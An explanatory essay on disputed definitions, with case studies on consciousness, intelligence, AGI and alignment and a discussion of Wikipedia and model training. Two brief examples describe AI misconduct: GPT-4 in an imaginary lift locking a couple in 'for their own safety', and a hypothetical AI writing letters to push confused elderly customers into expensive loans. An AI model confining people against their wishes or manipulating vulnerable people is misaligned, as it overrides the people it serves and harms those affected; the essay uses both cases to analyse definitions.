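# How language models should represent definitions that are still under dispute

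## What it means for a definition to be in dispute

A definition is in dispute when competent users of a word disagree about what it means and know that they disagree. "Consciousness", "intelligence" and "alignment" (the word AI researchers use for making a system act as people intend) all have disputed definitions. A language model asked "What is consciousness?" can give one definition, set out the competing ones, or choose one to suit the purpose of the question. If it chooses by purpose, a nurse checking a patient after a head injury and a student writing a philosophy essay will get different answers.

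Which of these is sensible depends a good deal on why the definitions differ, because many words have more than one definition that nobody disputes.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and two kinds of dispute

"Bank" is ambiguous. It can mean a business that keeps money or the edge of a river, and nobody who uses it in one sense thinks the other is a mistake. Context usually shows which one a speaker means, and when it doesn't, the listener can ask.

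Philosophers call a word like "tall" vague because it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Pennanen's dissertation *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021) gives the example of a man two metres tall, who is clearly tall by ordinary standards but may not be tall for a basketball player. Naming the standard helps, but some borderline cases will remain that no further fact about the man can settle. People who disagree about those cases can still agree about the clear ones.

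In a verbal dispute, two people disagree only because they are using a word in different senses. Suppose a botanist and a cook argue about whether a tomato is a fruit. The botanist means the seed-bearing structure that forms from the ovary of a flowering plant, the sense given in Hitchcock's guide *Definition*, while the cook means something sweet that belongs in a dessert. They agree on every fact about the tomato, and their disagreement ends once each has explained the word. The philosopher David Chalmers uses this as the test for a verbal dispute.

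Some disputes about a definition continue even after the parties agree on the facts and explain what they mean. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) opens with two claims about a picture. If people disagree about whether it is painted in oil or tempera, they know what would make it oil and can check. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may have all the same facts and may have explained themselves at length, yet each will still maintain that their own use of "work of art" is the proper one. Gallie named such concepts essentially contested. Using one properly involves endless argument about its proper use, and although no argument can settle the matter, the parties have "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" to offer. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Pennanen discusses, distinguishes this from vagueness by comparing a vague word to a circle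 with a clear centre and a fuzzy rim, whereas people who dispute an essentially contested concept disagree about where to draw the circle.

In practice the four overlap. If someone says that cats make good pets and a listener objects that tigers are cats, clarifying the scope settles the matter. Two people who differ over whether social justice applies within one country or across the whole world also seem to be using a term at different levels of generality, but clarifying the scope may not help them much, because the scope is what they disagree about. Waldron thinks that a plain ambiguity can turn into a contest once a word has a history of political argument. A chatbot that answered every such question with "it depends what you mean" would handle tomatoes well but not social justice.

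### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie set conditions for calling a concept "essentially contested" so that the term would not cover every long dispute. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. Democracy illustrates all of the conditions and a weakness in them.

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with value. To call a decision democratic is normally to approve of it.
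2. The thing it values is internally complex, although people value it as a whole. A democracy has many working parts.
3. People can describe it in rival ways by ranking those parts differently, and no ranking is absurd at the outset. For some, democracy is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. For others it is mainly the equal chance of every citizen to reach office, or the continuous participation of citizens in political life at all levels.
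4. The concept is open: what it values can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can lay down in advance. Democratic targets rise and fall with what is possible.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use, and has at least some appreciation of their criteria. Gallie's phrase is that people use the concept "both aggressively and defensively".
6. The rival uses all descend from an original exemplar whose authority every party accepts. For democracy this is a long and rather vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality; Gallie points to the many different movements that claim the French Revolution.
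7. It is at least plausible that the continuing competition between the rival uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

Gallie added the last two conditions to answer an objection he raised against himself. He had illustrated his idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, which has no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. The objection is that the supporters may simply be confused. One team is trying to bowl fast and the other is trying to bowl straight, and the quarrel continues because of "the deluded belief that the different teams are all playing the same game". In that case nothing is essentially contested, because the supporters are using one name for two concepts, and the quarrel should stop when somebody separates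 them.

Gallie conceded that his first five conditions cannot rule out that the teams are playing different games. He answered that they are in one contest if they all learned to play by imitating the same admired team and came to weight its virtues differently. Pennanen reports Mark Criley's reply that an exemplar can be an exemplar of any number of things. A team that everyone admires for its speed, accuracy and swerve could be the model for three different games, so imitating the same team does not prove that the imitators share a concept. This objection seems to merit more attention than Gallie's defenders have given it. The condition about fruitful competition is weaker still. Gallie called his defence "conditional in the extreme", and when he came to democracy he asked whether the competition might merely fan the conflict between nations, but declined to answer.

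Another objection is to the word "essentially". The political theorist Terence Ball argued that a list of past disagreements, however long, shows only that people have disagreed, not that they must keep disagreeing. That is true, but Pennanen answers that neither Gallie nor his followers argued from such a list.

Others have looked for a better test than Gallie's exemplar. John Kekes proposed that a contest is real when the parties agree on the general area they are arguing about and share the problem that started the argument. Pennanen accepts this as good evidence that they are discussing the same topic, but people can discuss the same topic using different concepts. Hitchcock suggests looking for an abstract description that both definitions make more specific. He borrows this from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that rival theories of justice are all theories of how to assign basic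 rights and duties and divide the benefits and burdens of living together. The definitions are competing conceptions of one concept if such a description exists, and otherwise they give the word different meanings. Hitchcock tries this on 17 definitions of "critical thinking" collected by the educational theorist Robert Ennis, and finds that they all fit the description "careful thinking directed to a goal". His test is easier to apply than Gallie's, but a sufficiently abstract description will cover nearly anything.

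Pennanen concludes that a word becomes contested when people use it to argue for rival solutions to a problem that matters to them all, and that no concept is essentially contested because of its inner structure. On this account, "democracy" can be fiercely contested in an argument about voting rights and not contested at all in a geography quiz. The account gives up some of what made Gallie's thesis exciting, but it suits a chatbot better than a fixed list of contested words would, because users bring the same word to a model in both kinds of conversation.

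A definition can be in dispute without meeting all of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. One condition is that the concept must describe a valued achievement. Astronomers argued for years over the definition of "planet", although being a planet is not an achievement.

### Reporting, stipulating and advocating

Hitchcock also distinguishes three things people do when they define a word: report how it is already used, stipulate how to take it in a particular context, or advocate a position. His best example is "selfish". In dictionaries, which report usage, a selfish person is one who cares only, or primarily, for himself, regardless of others. In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins stipulated that behaviour is selfish if it raises an entity's own chances of survival at another's expense, whatever its motives. The novelist Ayn Rand, who wanted to defend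 selfishness as a virtue, wrote that the word's "exact meaning and dictionary definition" was concern with one's own interests. The dictionaries Hitchcock consulted do not support her. She broadened the word to suit her argument by leaving out "only", and presented the result as a report.

Reporting, stipulating and advocating a definition are judged by different standards. A report is right if it matches how people use the word. A stipulation is neither true nor false, but it can be unclear, badly suited to its purpose, or misleading to readers who assume the ordinary sense (Hitchcock thinks that Dawkins runs this risk). It also has to come from someone with the right to make it, such as an author for a book or a legislature for a statute. Advocacy needs supporting reasons. A single definition can do all three at once, as when someone defines "brave" to capture what most people mean, fix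 what the speaker means and praise the people it covers.

A definition can partly report how a word is used and partly stipulate what it will mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, a definition that keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. Its defenders may offer it as an improvement on the old concept, or only as a "good thing to mean" by the word for a particular purpose. The astronomers' 2006 redefinition of "planet" was an explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets, and it preserved much of the earlier usage while being considerably clearer.

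Reporting, stipulating and advocating a definition can all take the same grammatical form. "Consciousness is the capacity for subjective experience" might be a report of how many philosophers talk, a stipulation for the length of one answer, or one side of an argument. A reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which. A chatbot has no authority to settle the word's meaning for its readers, and Hitchcock holds that someone who tries to stipulate a meaning without that authority is really advocating it. An unqualified one-line definition of a disputed word is therefore at best a true report of one use among several, and at worst advocacy that looks like a dictionary entry.

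### Wikipedia's rules and a model's training

Wikipedia's editors faced disputed definitions long before anyone built a chatbot on a large language model, and such models learn partly from Wikipedia articles. An article opens with a lead, a short summary whose first sentence usually defines the subject. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about the wording, and a revision history, which keeps every earlier version and shows who changed what. Anyone can therefore read a definition alongside the argument that produced it, which is rarely possible with a printed encyclopedia.

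Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy governs those arguments. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became one of its critics, compares an early wording of the policy with the present one. His January 2002 draft said that an article should fairly represent all sides of a dispute, and should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The policy now asks editors to present every significant view found in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias".

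In that sentence, "proportionately" means that each view gets space according to its support in reliable sources, a requirement called due weight. A view with hardly any support may get none. This guards against false balance, the presentation of two views as equally supported when they are not. For example, an article on the Earth does not give half its lead to the view that it is flat. The proportions are harder to judge when a definition is disputed, because editors have to decide which sources count, and philosophers, neurologists and the general public may use "consciousness" differently without any of them being a fringe. Another core policy forbids original research, so editors may not write an explication of their own. They can only report existing definitions, and the one they put in the lead's first sentence has an advantage over the rest.

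A language model acquires its definitions differently, by learning to predict text. Developers collect an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and Wikipedia, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. After the words "consciousness is", it assigns probabilities to many continuations instead of looking up an entry in a glossary. Those probabilities depend on the preceding text. A passage from a hospital manual makes continuations about wakefulness and response to stimuli more probable, while one from a philosophy seminar does the same for continuations about experience.

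Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by post-training. They train it on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare or score its answers, and adjust it so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable. The model will tend to give a short, confident definition if the raters like those, or to list several views if the raters' instructions ask for that on contested questions. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, in line with the probabilities, so two people who ask "What is consciousness?" can get different wordings, and sometimes different definitions.

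## Three examples: consciousness, intelligence and alignment

Two people who define a word differently may be using it in different senses, disagreeing about the facts, or valuing different things. The disputes over consciousness, intelligence and alignment mix these in different proportions, so an answer that works for one word can fail for another.

### Four senses of "consciousness"

A doctor who asks whether a patient has regained consciousness mostly wants to know whether she is awake and responding. Psychologists often mean being aware of something, so that one can act on it or report it. Others mean self-awareness, as the philosopher John Locke did in 1690 when he defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a man's own mind". Many philosophers mean what Thomas Nagel meant in 1974 when he asked what it is like to be a bat. In this sense, a creature is conscious if there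 is something it is like to be that creature.

A person can be conscious in one of these senses but not in another. Some people with severe brain damage open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis while they scanned her brain, and saw activity much like that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction. She was awake, and Owen concluded that she was also aware. Some critics suspected that the word "tennis" had set off the activity automatically. This disagreement was about the facts, so further scans could help to settle it without anyone changing a definition.

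The choice of sense matters more with animals and infants. If consciousness is awareness of one's surroundings, a single-celled creature that swims away from acid may have it, but a newborn baby may not if consciousness requires awareness of one's own awareness.

A nurse and a philosopher who use "consciousness" differently can usually clear up the confusion in a minute. Consciousness researchers, however, have never agreed on what they mean by the word, the philosopher Tim Bayne writes in *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (2026). Some disciplines use it to mean sentience, others use it to mean awareness, and others use it interchangeably with "experience", so it is hard to tell whether they are all studying the same thing. Because synonyms don't help much, Bayne considers defining it by example, as one might explain "jazz" by pointing to Miles Davis. For instance, tasting a ripe strawberry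 feels like something, while being deeply sedated does not. In the 1990s the philosopher Ned Block named states that feel like something "phenomenal consciousness".

Examples identify the clear cases, but they don't tell anyone whether it feels like something to be a bee. Bayne's deeper doubt is whether "consciousness" is a good scientific concept. Such a concept groups things that share an underlying nature, and "consciousness" may group things that don't belong together, or leave out some that do. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin and Croatian have no synonym for phenomenal consciousness. As Bayne admits, those languages have no native synonym for "quark" either, so a missing word doesn't show that a concept is a bad one. But if his doubt is justified, a model could report every current use of "consciousness" correctly and still be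 of no use to a researcher. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) reviews the whole field and puts a formal definition aside.

### Critch's 17 notions

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the confusion is much worse than most people realise. Between 2008 and 2018 he had long conversations about consciousness with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He asked whether they were conscious, and set aside the three or so who said no or weren't sure. He asked the rest how they could tell, then had them attend to what they had noticed in themselves and describe it. If someone said "awareness" or "experience", he pushed for an account of its structure detailed enough that he could in principle write a program to check another mind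 for it. Getting one often took two to five pushes.

Critch remembers 17 different answers from about thirty of these conversations, each given by at most about three people. Some people described introspection, and others a sense of purpose, the goodness and badness of pleasure and pain, or the feeling of being awake. A couple described knowing where their limbs were. One described the sense of balance, and is the only person Critch does not remember calling what they described valuable. When he told people what others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

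Critch concludes that people use "consciousness" for whatever inner process they value for its own sake. They can therefore agree that conscious beings deserve protection while meaning different things by "conscious". He calls this a conflationary alliance, a coalition that is large because its members conflate several concepts. Such an alliance lasts only if its members resist clarification, since more precise words would split them into factions. In one of his imaginary dialogues, Bob tells Alice that she shouldn't eat pigs because they are conscious. Alice replies that there is no scientific consensus on what consciousness is, and keeps eating her pork chop. Her reply is true, but it lets her avoid answering him. A chatbot that answered every question about animal welfare with a survey of definitions would help its users avoid the issue in much the same way.

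Critch describes his method as "extremely informal". He took few notes and reported the answers from memory years later. Several readers of the post made a more serious objection, that he pushed people to go beyond terms like "awareness", "experience" and "something it is like". These are the shortest and most neutral ways people have of pointing at the thing they mean. Once Critch had ruled them out, people had to guess at a mechanism that nobody understands, and he counted their guesses as meanings. If someone in 1700 had asked thirty people for the inner structure of lightning, the answers would have varied wildly, but all thirty would still have been talking about lightning. One later reviewer thought the idea of an alliance valuable and probably right, but called the post "an anti-example" of the kind of study they wanted to see.

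The objection looks right for most of the list. Introspection, perception of perception and awareness of awareness could easily be three attempts to describe one thing. The objection is less convincing for wakefulness and the sense of balance, although someone questioned for an hour may give an example when they meant to give a definition. People's surprise is also weak evidence, because rival theories of a single phenomenon might surprise them just as much.

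The alliance could be real even if the interviews fail to show it. It requires only that people agree that consciousness matters morally but would disagree if they had to say exactly what they were protecting. People may also resist a precise definition simply because consciousness is still too poorly understood for anyone to give a good one. If Critch is right, people are having a verbal dispute without noticing because their shared values hide it, whereas if his critics are right, people mostly mean the same thing and disagree about how it works.

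### The quarrel over integrated information theory

A 2021 survey cited by The New York Times (2025) counted 29 scientific theories of how consciousness works. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with colleagues, starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified and rich in detail. According to the theory, the kind of physical system that could produce these features has many parts that process information separately and also combine it. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) explains that a single number, phi, is supposed to measure how richly the parts are integrated. The theory implies that plants might be slightly conscious. According to its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, a person consciously experiences something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast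 information about it to the rest of the brain.

Supporters of both theories agreed to a joint test. The Cogitate Consortium used three techniques to record the brain activity of 267 volunteers as they played video games designed to show what they had consciously seen. In June 2023 the team announced that each theory had made some correct predictions and some wrong ones. Press coverage still presented integrated information theory as a leading theory, which annoyed some researchers. That September, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

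The letter added a second disputed word, "pseudoscience". According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, the signatories did not clearly define it. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who co-wrote the letter, suggested that it means something without much scientific support that "masquerades as if it is already very scientifically established". By that definition, a theory could stop being pseudoscience if its supporters made more modest claims. Lau added that some of his co-authors objected instead that nobody can test the theory's core assumptions.

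The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who does not support the theory, called the label inflammatory. He said the theory's core claims are harder to test because it is more ambitious, but some of its predictions about brain activity are testable. Liad Mudrik, who helped to lead the joint test, said her team had falsified one of these predictions. Hoel (2023) noted in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* that the letter had about ten times as many signatories as citations. Even some critics of the theory called the letter "so bad", according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023). In an earlier survey of researchers, cited in The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, almost half had called the theory promising.

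The two sides resumed the dispute in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The signatories now based their case on testability. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argues that the theory's core claims are "untestable even in principle". Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the theory starts from consciousness, which is subjective, and explains it in objective, testable terms. They blamed the attacks on a crisis in the dominant approach, which treats consciousness as a matter of performing the right computations. They also wrote that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", as The New York Times reports. A third comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025), examined the charge critically and looked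 for lessons in the dispute.

To some extent the two sides were arguing about different claims. Mudrik is right that a prediction about where and when brain activity occurs can fail, and one did. The critics object to the claim that consciousness consists in integrated information. They are right that such a failure does little to refute that claim, because nobody has an independent way to find out whether a plant feels anything. But the same difficulty faces any theory of experience in things that cannot report it, and supporters of rival theories avoid it mostly by claiming less about plants.

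Both sides mean roughly the same thing by "consciousness", namely subjective experience, but they disagree about what produces it and what counts as science. They also disagreed about values. According to Daily Nous, the signatories worried about the theory's effect on clinical and ethical questions, while their opponents worried that such accusations could damage the whole field. The argument has since widened. In October 2026, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen asked in *Neuron* whether the grand theories of consciousness have proved useful, and Highfield reports that they concluded they have not.

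A model that lists "integrated information" and "wakefulness" as two definitions of consciousness has mixed a theory of consciousness with a sense of the word. This is like listing "H₂O" and "a drink" as competing definitions of water.

### Intelligence as achievement and as a test score

Two dozen prominent theorists asked to define intelligence gave two dozen somewhat different definitions, according to a 1995 report for the American Psychological Association. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions and drew on their common features to write their own: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

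They also turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a person or a program, and μ is one of its possible environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The formula adds up the agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 2^10, or 1,024, times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program.

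No general method can compute K, so nobody can work out an exact score for any agent. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. Legg and Hutter knew this and meant the formula as an ideal for practical tests to approximate. Their definition is an explication in Carnap's sense, and it drops several things that other definitions include, such as self-awareness and knowledge of emotions, except where they help the agent reach its goals.

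The AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can give a system skill through enough training data or built-in knowledge, so we learn little about the system from its skill alone. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it has had. Suppose a program needs ten million games of chess to reach a level that a child reaches after a few hundred. They are equally good at chess, but by Chollet's definition the child shows far more intelligence. Both sides of this argument accept how many games each played, so they disagree largely about what to call intelligence.

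Psychologists who build tests start from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring suggested that intelligence is simply what the tests test. His definition replaces the dispute about what the word means with a dispute about which tests to use. Most psychologists accept that IQ tests measure part of intelligence, especially the part that helps with academic work, but many doubt that they measure all of it. Howard Gardner, for instance, wanted to include the ability to create an effective product and to find new problems.

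The correlations are well established. Their cause is a factual question, but whether the common factor should be called "intelligence" is partly a question of values, because the word is a compliment and institutions have used the tests to select immigrants, soldiers and job applicants. The psychometric view is also hard to apply to machines, because it rests on correlations found in humans. A chess program can beat every human at chess and be unable to do anything else, so a high score on one test is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

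A definition of intelligence can also affect what someone concludes about consciousness. In 2026 Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes, partly because intelligence and consciousness are different things. In *Unconscious by default?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects that they define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", which covers every ability an experiment could measure. Researchers studying human consciousness have made progress by examining functions such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Under the broad definition, metacognition in an AI would count only as more evidence of intelligence. Fleming concludes that the definition rules out AI consciousness before anyone has run an experiment.

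This is a good objection to the distinction, but it does not answer the whole article. As Fleming says, Seth, Block and Tononi also argue against the view that computation is sufficient for consciousness, and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. His post deals with the first of these arguments. Still, a chatbot that adopted the broad definition without comment when answering a question about AI consciousness would be taking a side in a current dispute.

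### Artificial general intelligence

The dispute over intelligence has commercial consequences when it concerns "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024 the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft also had a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. The companies needed a definition that lawyers could apply because Microsoft's rights under their contract depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but the profit threshold is a very poor account of what most people mean by intelligence.

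In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues proposed a testable definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* describes it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on decades of test results. It groups them into ten areas, such as general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both did well on knowledge and very badly on storing new memories. Those models are now old, but researchers can apply the same method to newer ones.

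The definition improves on "human-level AI" because people can check a claim against it. However, its equal weights are a stipulation, and nothing in psychology shows that mental speed and mathematics each make up a tenth of the mind. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that a total score could mislead, since a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The definition would also classify some systems differently from the one in OpenAI's charter. A system that does most paid work better than people, but keeps notes in files instead of remembering them, could count as AGI under the charter but not under the test. Another system might match a well-educated adult in all ten areas but fall short of the charter's definition because surgeons, plumbers and other specialists still do their jobs better.

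Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's main goal. They wrote that the shared phrase creates an illusion of consensus and makes choices about what AI should be for look like technical questions. They would prefer researchers to name more specific goals and accept that there will be several. Supporters of a single definition can rightly object that without one, a company may announce AGI whenever it likes. The ten separate scores avoid most of this problem, because a statement such as "This model cannot store new memories" can be checked whether or not people agree on what AGI means.

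### Alignment with whom, and with what

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when in fact the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though a more knowledgeable assistant would do better.

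In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel set out a range of things an AI could be aligned with. It might follow a person's literal instructions, or what the person intended by them. It might follow the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, or those they would have if they were rational and better informed. It might serve their interests, or act on values, doing what it morally ought to do. Gabriel finds difficulties with each of these. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. They might look for common ground such as human rights, ask which principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or vote, in which case the preferences of the whole group would count for more than those of the individual user.

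Suppose a lender's manager asks an AI to write letters that will get confused elderly customers to sign expensive loans. The AI understands exactly what he wants and writes excellent letters. It is aligned with the manager by Christiano's definition, but misaligned by almost any definition based on shared moral principles. If the AI refuses, each definition gives the opposite result.

Christiano wants a name for one technical problem, getting a system to try to do what someone wants, which can fail even if everyone agrees about ethics. Many researchers now call this intent alignment. He is not recommending that AIs help cheat the elderly. If the parties use the separate terms "intent alignment" and "value alignment", they can agree on every verdict about the letters, which is a good sign that this part of the dispute was verbal.

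Some of the dispute remains after the renaming. People still disagree about values, such as whether a company should build an AI that serves its operator or one that sometimes overrules the operator, and who should choose the principles for the second kind. They also disagree about facts, such as whether developers could fix an AI's moral mistakes later if they first made sure that it took instructions. "Aligned" is also a term of praise, so a company that calls its model aligned gets credit for more than obedience, whichever definition it had in mind. Critch mentions alignment as another word that may hold an alliance together, though he does not argue the case. His suggestion is plausible, since a product manager and a moral philosopher can both say they favour alignment while meaning different things by it.

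### How Wikipedia introduces the three

Wikipedia's editors treat the three words differently. The article "Consciousness" begins with a single definition, awareness of "something internal to one's self" or of one's surroundings. Two sentences later, the reader learns that there is no consensus "on what exactly needs to be studied", or on whether consciousness is a scientific concept at all. The rest of the lead mentions the medical sense and a range of others, from wakefulness to a sense of selfhood. The first sentence summarizes the awareness sense reasonably well, but a reader who stopped there would miss the "what it is like" sense.

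"Intelligence" opens with the statement that people have defined it in many ways, then lists eleven capacities, including logic, creativity and self-awareness. These read more like components of people's definitions than competing definitions, since hardly anyone believes that intelligence is only logic or only creativity. The next sentence describes intelligence more generally as the ability to perceive or infer information and keep it as knowledge for use in adaptive behaviour. The competing definitions are further down, in a table of quotations from people including Alfred Binet, who devised an early intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter.

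The lead of "AI alignment" gives one definition and does not mention any disagreement about it. Under this definition, the aim is to get AI to follow the "intended goals, preferences, or ethical principles" of a person or a group. The "or" joins things that Christiano and Gabriel distinguish. The second sentence then uses only intentions as the test, counting a system as aligned "if it advances the intended objectives". By that test, the AI that writes the manager's letters is aligned and the one that refuses is not. The assistant that buys apples isn't aligned, because it does not advance what its operator intended, but it is hardly misaligned either, because the third sentence defines misalignment as pursuing an unintended objective.

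The body of the article does list several ways people define the target of alignment: the goals of designers or users, widely shared values, objective ethical standards, legal requirements, and what the designers would intend if they were better informed. A later passage on machine ethics raises the question again, but neither passage identifies who holds each view or gives their reasons, so a reader would learn that definitions differ but not that people argue about them.

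Putting the dispute first can also crowd out other information. In November 2024, editors removed the "good article" status, which marks articles that have passed a review against set standards, from Wikipedia's "Consciousness". One reason was that its lead covered only the problem of definition, when readers may also want to know about the brain, animals, or the main theories. The lead is still mostly about what the word means.

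Editors of Wikipedia's article on integrated information theory also quarrelled on its talk page over criticism in the lead. The rule of due weight does not settle how much criticism belongs there. One editor can cite 124 signatories, many of them leading figures, to argue for putting the word "pseudoscience" near the top, while another can argue for putting it further down by citing the survey in which almost half of the researchers found the theory promising.

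## The view that a model should give one definition

The first sentence of a Wikipedia article has to define the subject, however long editors argue about the lead. Some people think a language model should also give one definition, even while the definition is disputed.

The simplest argument for giving one definition is that people usually ask for a definition because they need to use it. A nurse recording a patient's state of consciousness needs to know which box to tick, and a programmer reporting how often a chatbot "hallucinates" (roughly, makes things up) needs to know what to count. If a model gives them six definitions, they have to choose one before they can begin. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn against models that settle on one meaning of a term with several legitimate ones, but they grant that a model often has to pick one to be useful.

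### Researchers who need to share a word

People who work together also need to mean the same thing by a word. *In ML, everyone's Humpty Dumpty* (Bob, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, lists terms that have drifted from their older meanings in machine learning. "Bias" usually means expected error in statistics, but in machine learning it can mean almost any kind of error, or the constant term in a regression. When Bob found that a colleague was using "empirical Bayes" more broadly than he did, he went by Wikipedia's definition, which another colleague could more or less recite. A chatbot that gave everyone the same definition could help people coordinate in the same way. If it gave them different definitions, they might wrongly assume that they share a meaning.

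"Model collapse" shows what goes wrong when researchers don't share a definition. The term refers to the damage that may follow when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one of those papers, researchers repeatedly trained an image generator partly on its own output. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. A second team thought the same graph was more consistent with the model avoiding collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The two teams agreed about the data and disagreed only about what to call it, so more experiments would not have settled the dispute.

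A loose definition can also hide what a tool does. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged answers more often when the model expressed uncertainty than when it was confidently wrong, so they would work poorly for someone trying to catch confident mistakes.

Many researchers don't define their terms. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining what AI systems do. The survey found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They argue that the lack of formal definitions makes results hard to compare or build on.

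Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that definitions may be able to wait, since deep learning advanced quickly without much theory. They answer that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving, while explainability researchers have no comparably clear sign of progress. This is a fair answer, but it limits the argument, because a shared definition matters less where people can tell in some other way whether they are making progress.

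Most of these researchers do not ask everyone to use the same definition. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly decline to favour any of the eight, and ask only that authors state a definition and keep to it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers also recommend stating a definition, even a contested one, so that readers know how to interpret the results.

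### Rules that a model has to apply

A model that must follow a rule against "harmful" answers has to decide whether a particular answer breaks the rule, so it cannot respond with five conceptions of harm. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

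Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a training method called constitutional AI that depends on rules of this kind. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random from a list called the constitution. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use those judgments in further training. If "harm" includes hurt feelings in one judgment and only physical injury in the next, the model learns from inconsistent examples.

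He and colleagues measured how often such judgments differ. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and took cases from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Five models with downloadable weights judged whether the chatbot's response in each case complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases, and for two rules this happened in more than 85%. One of those two was about universal equality, and the other required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

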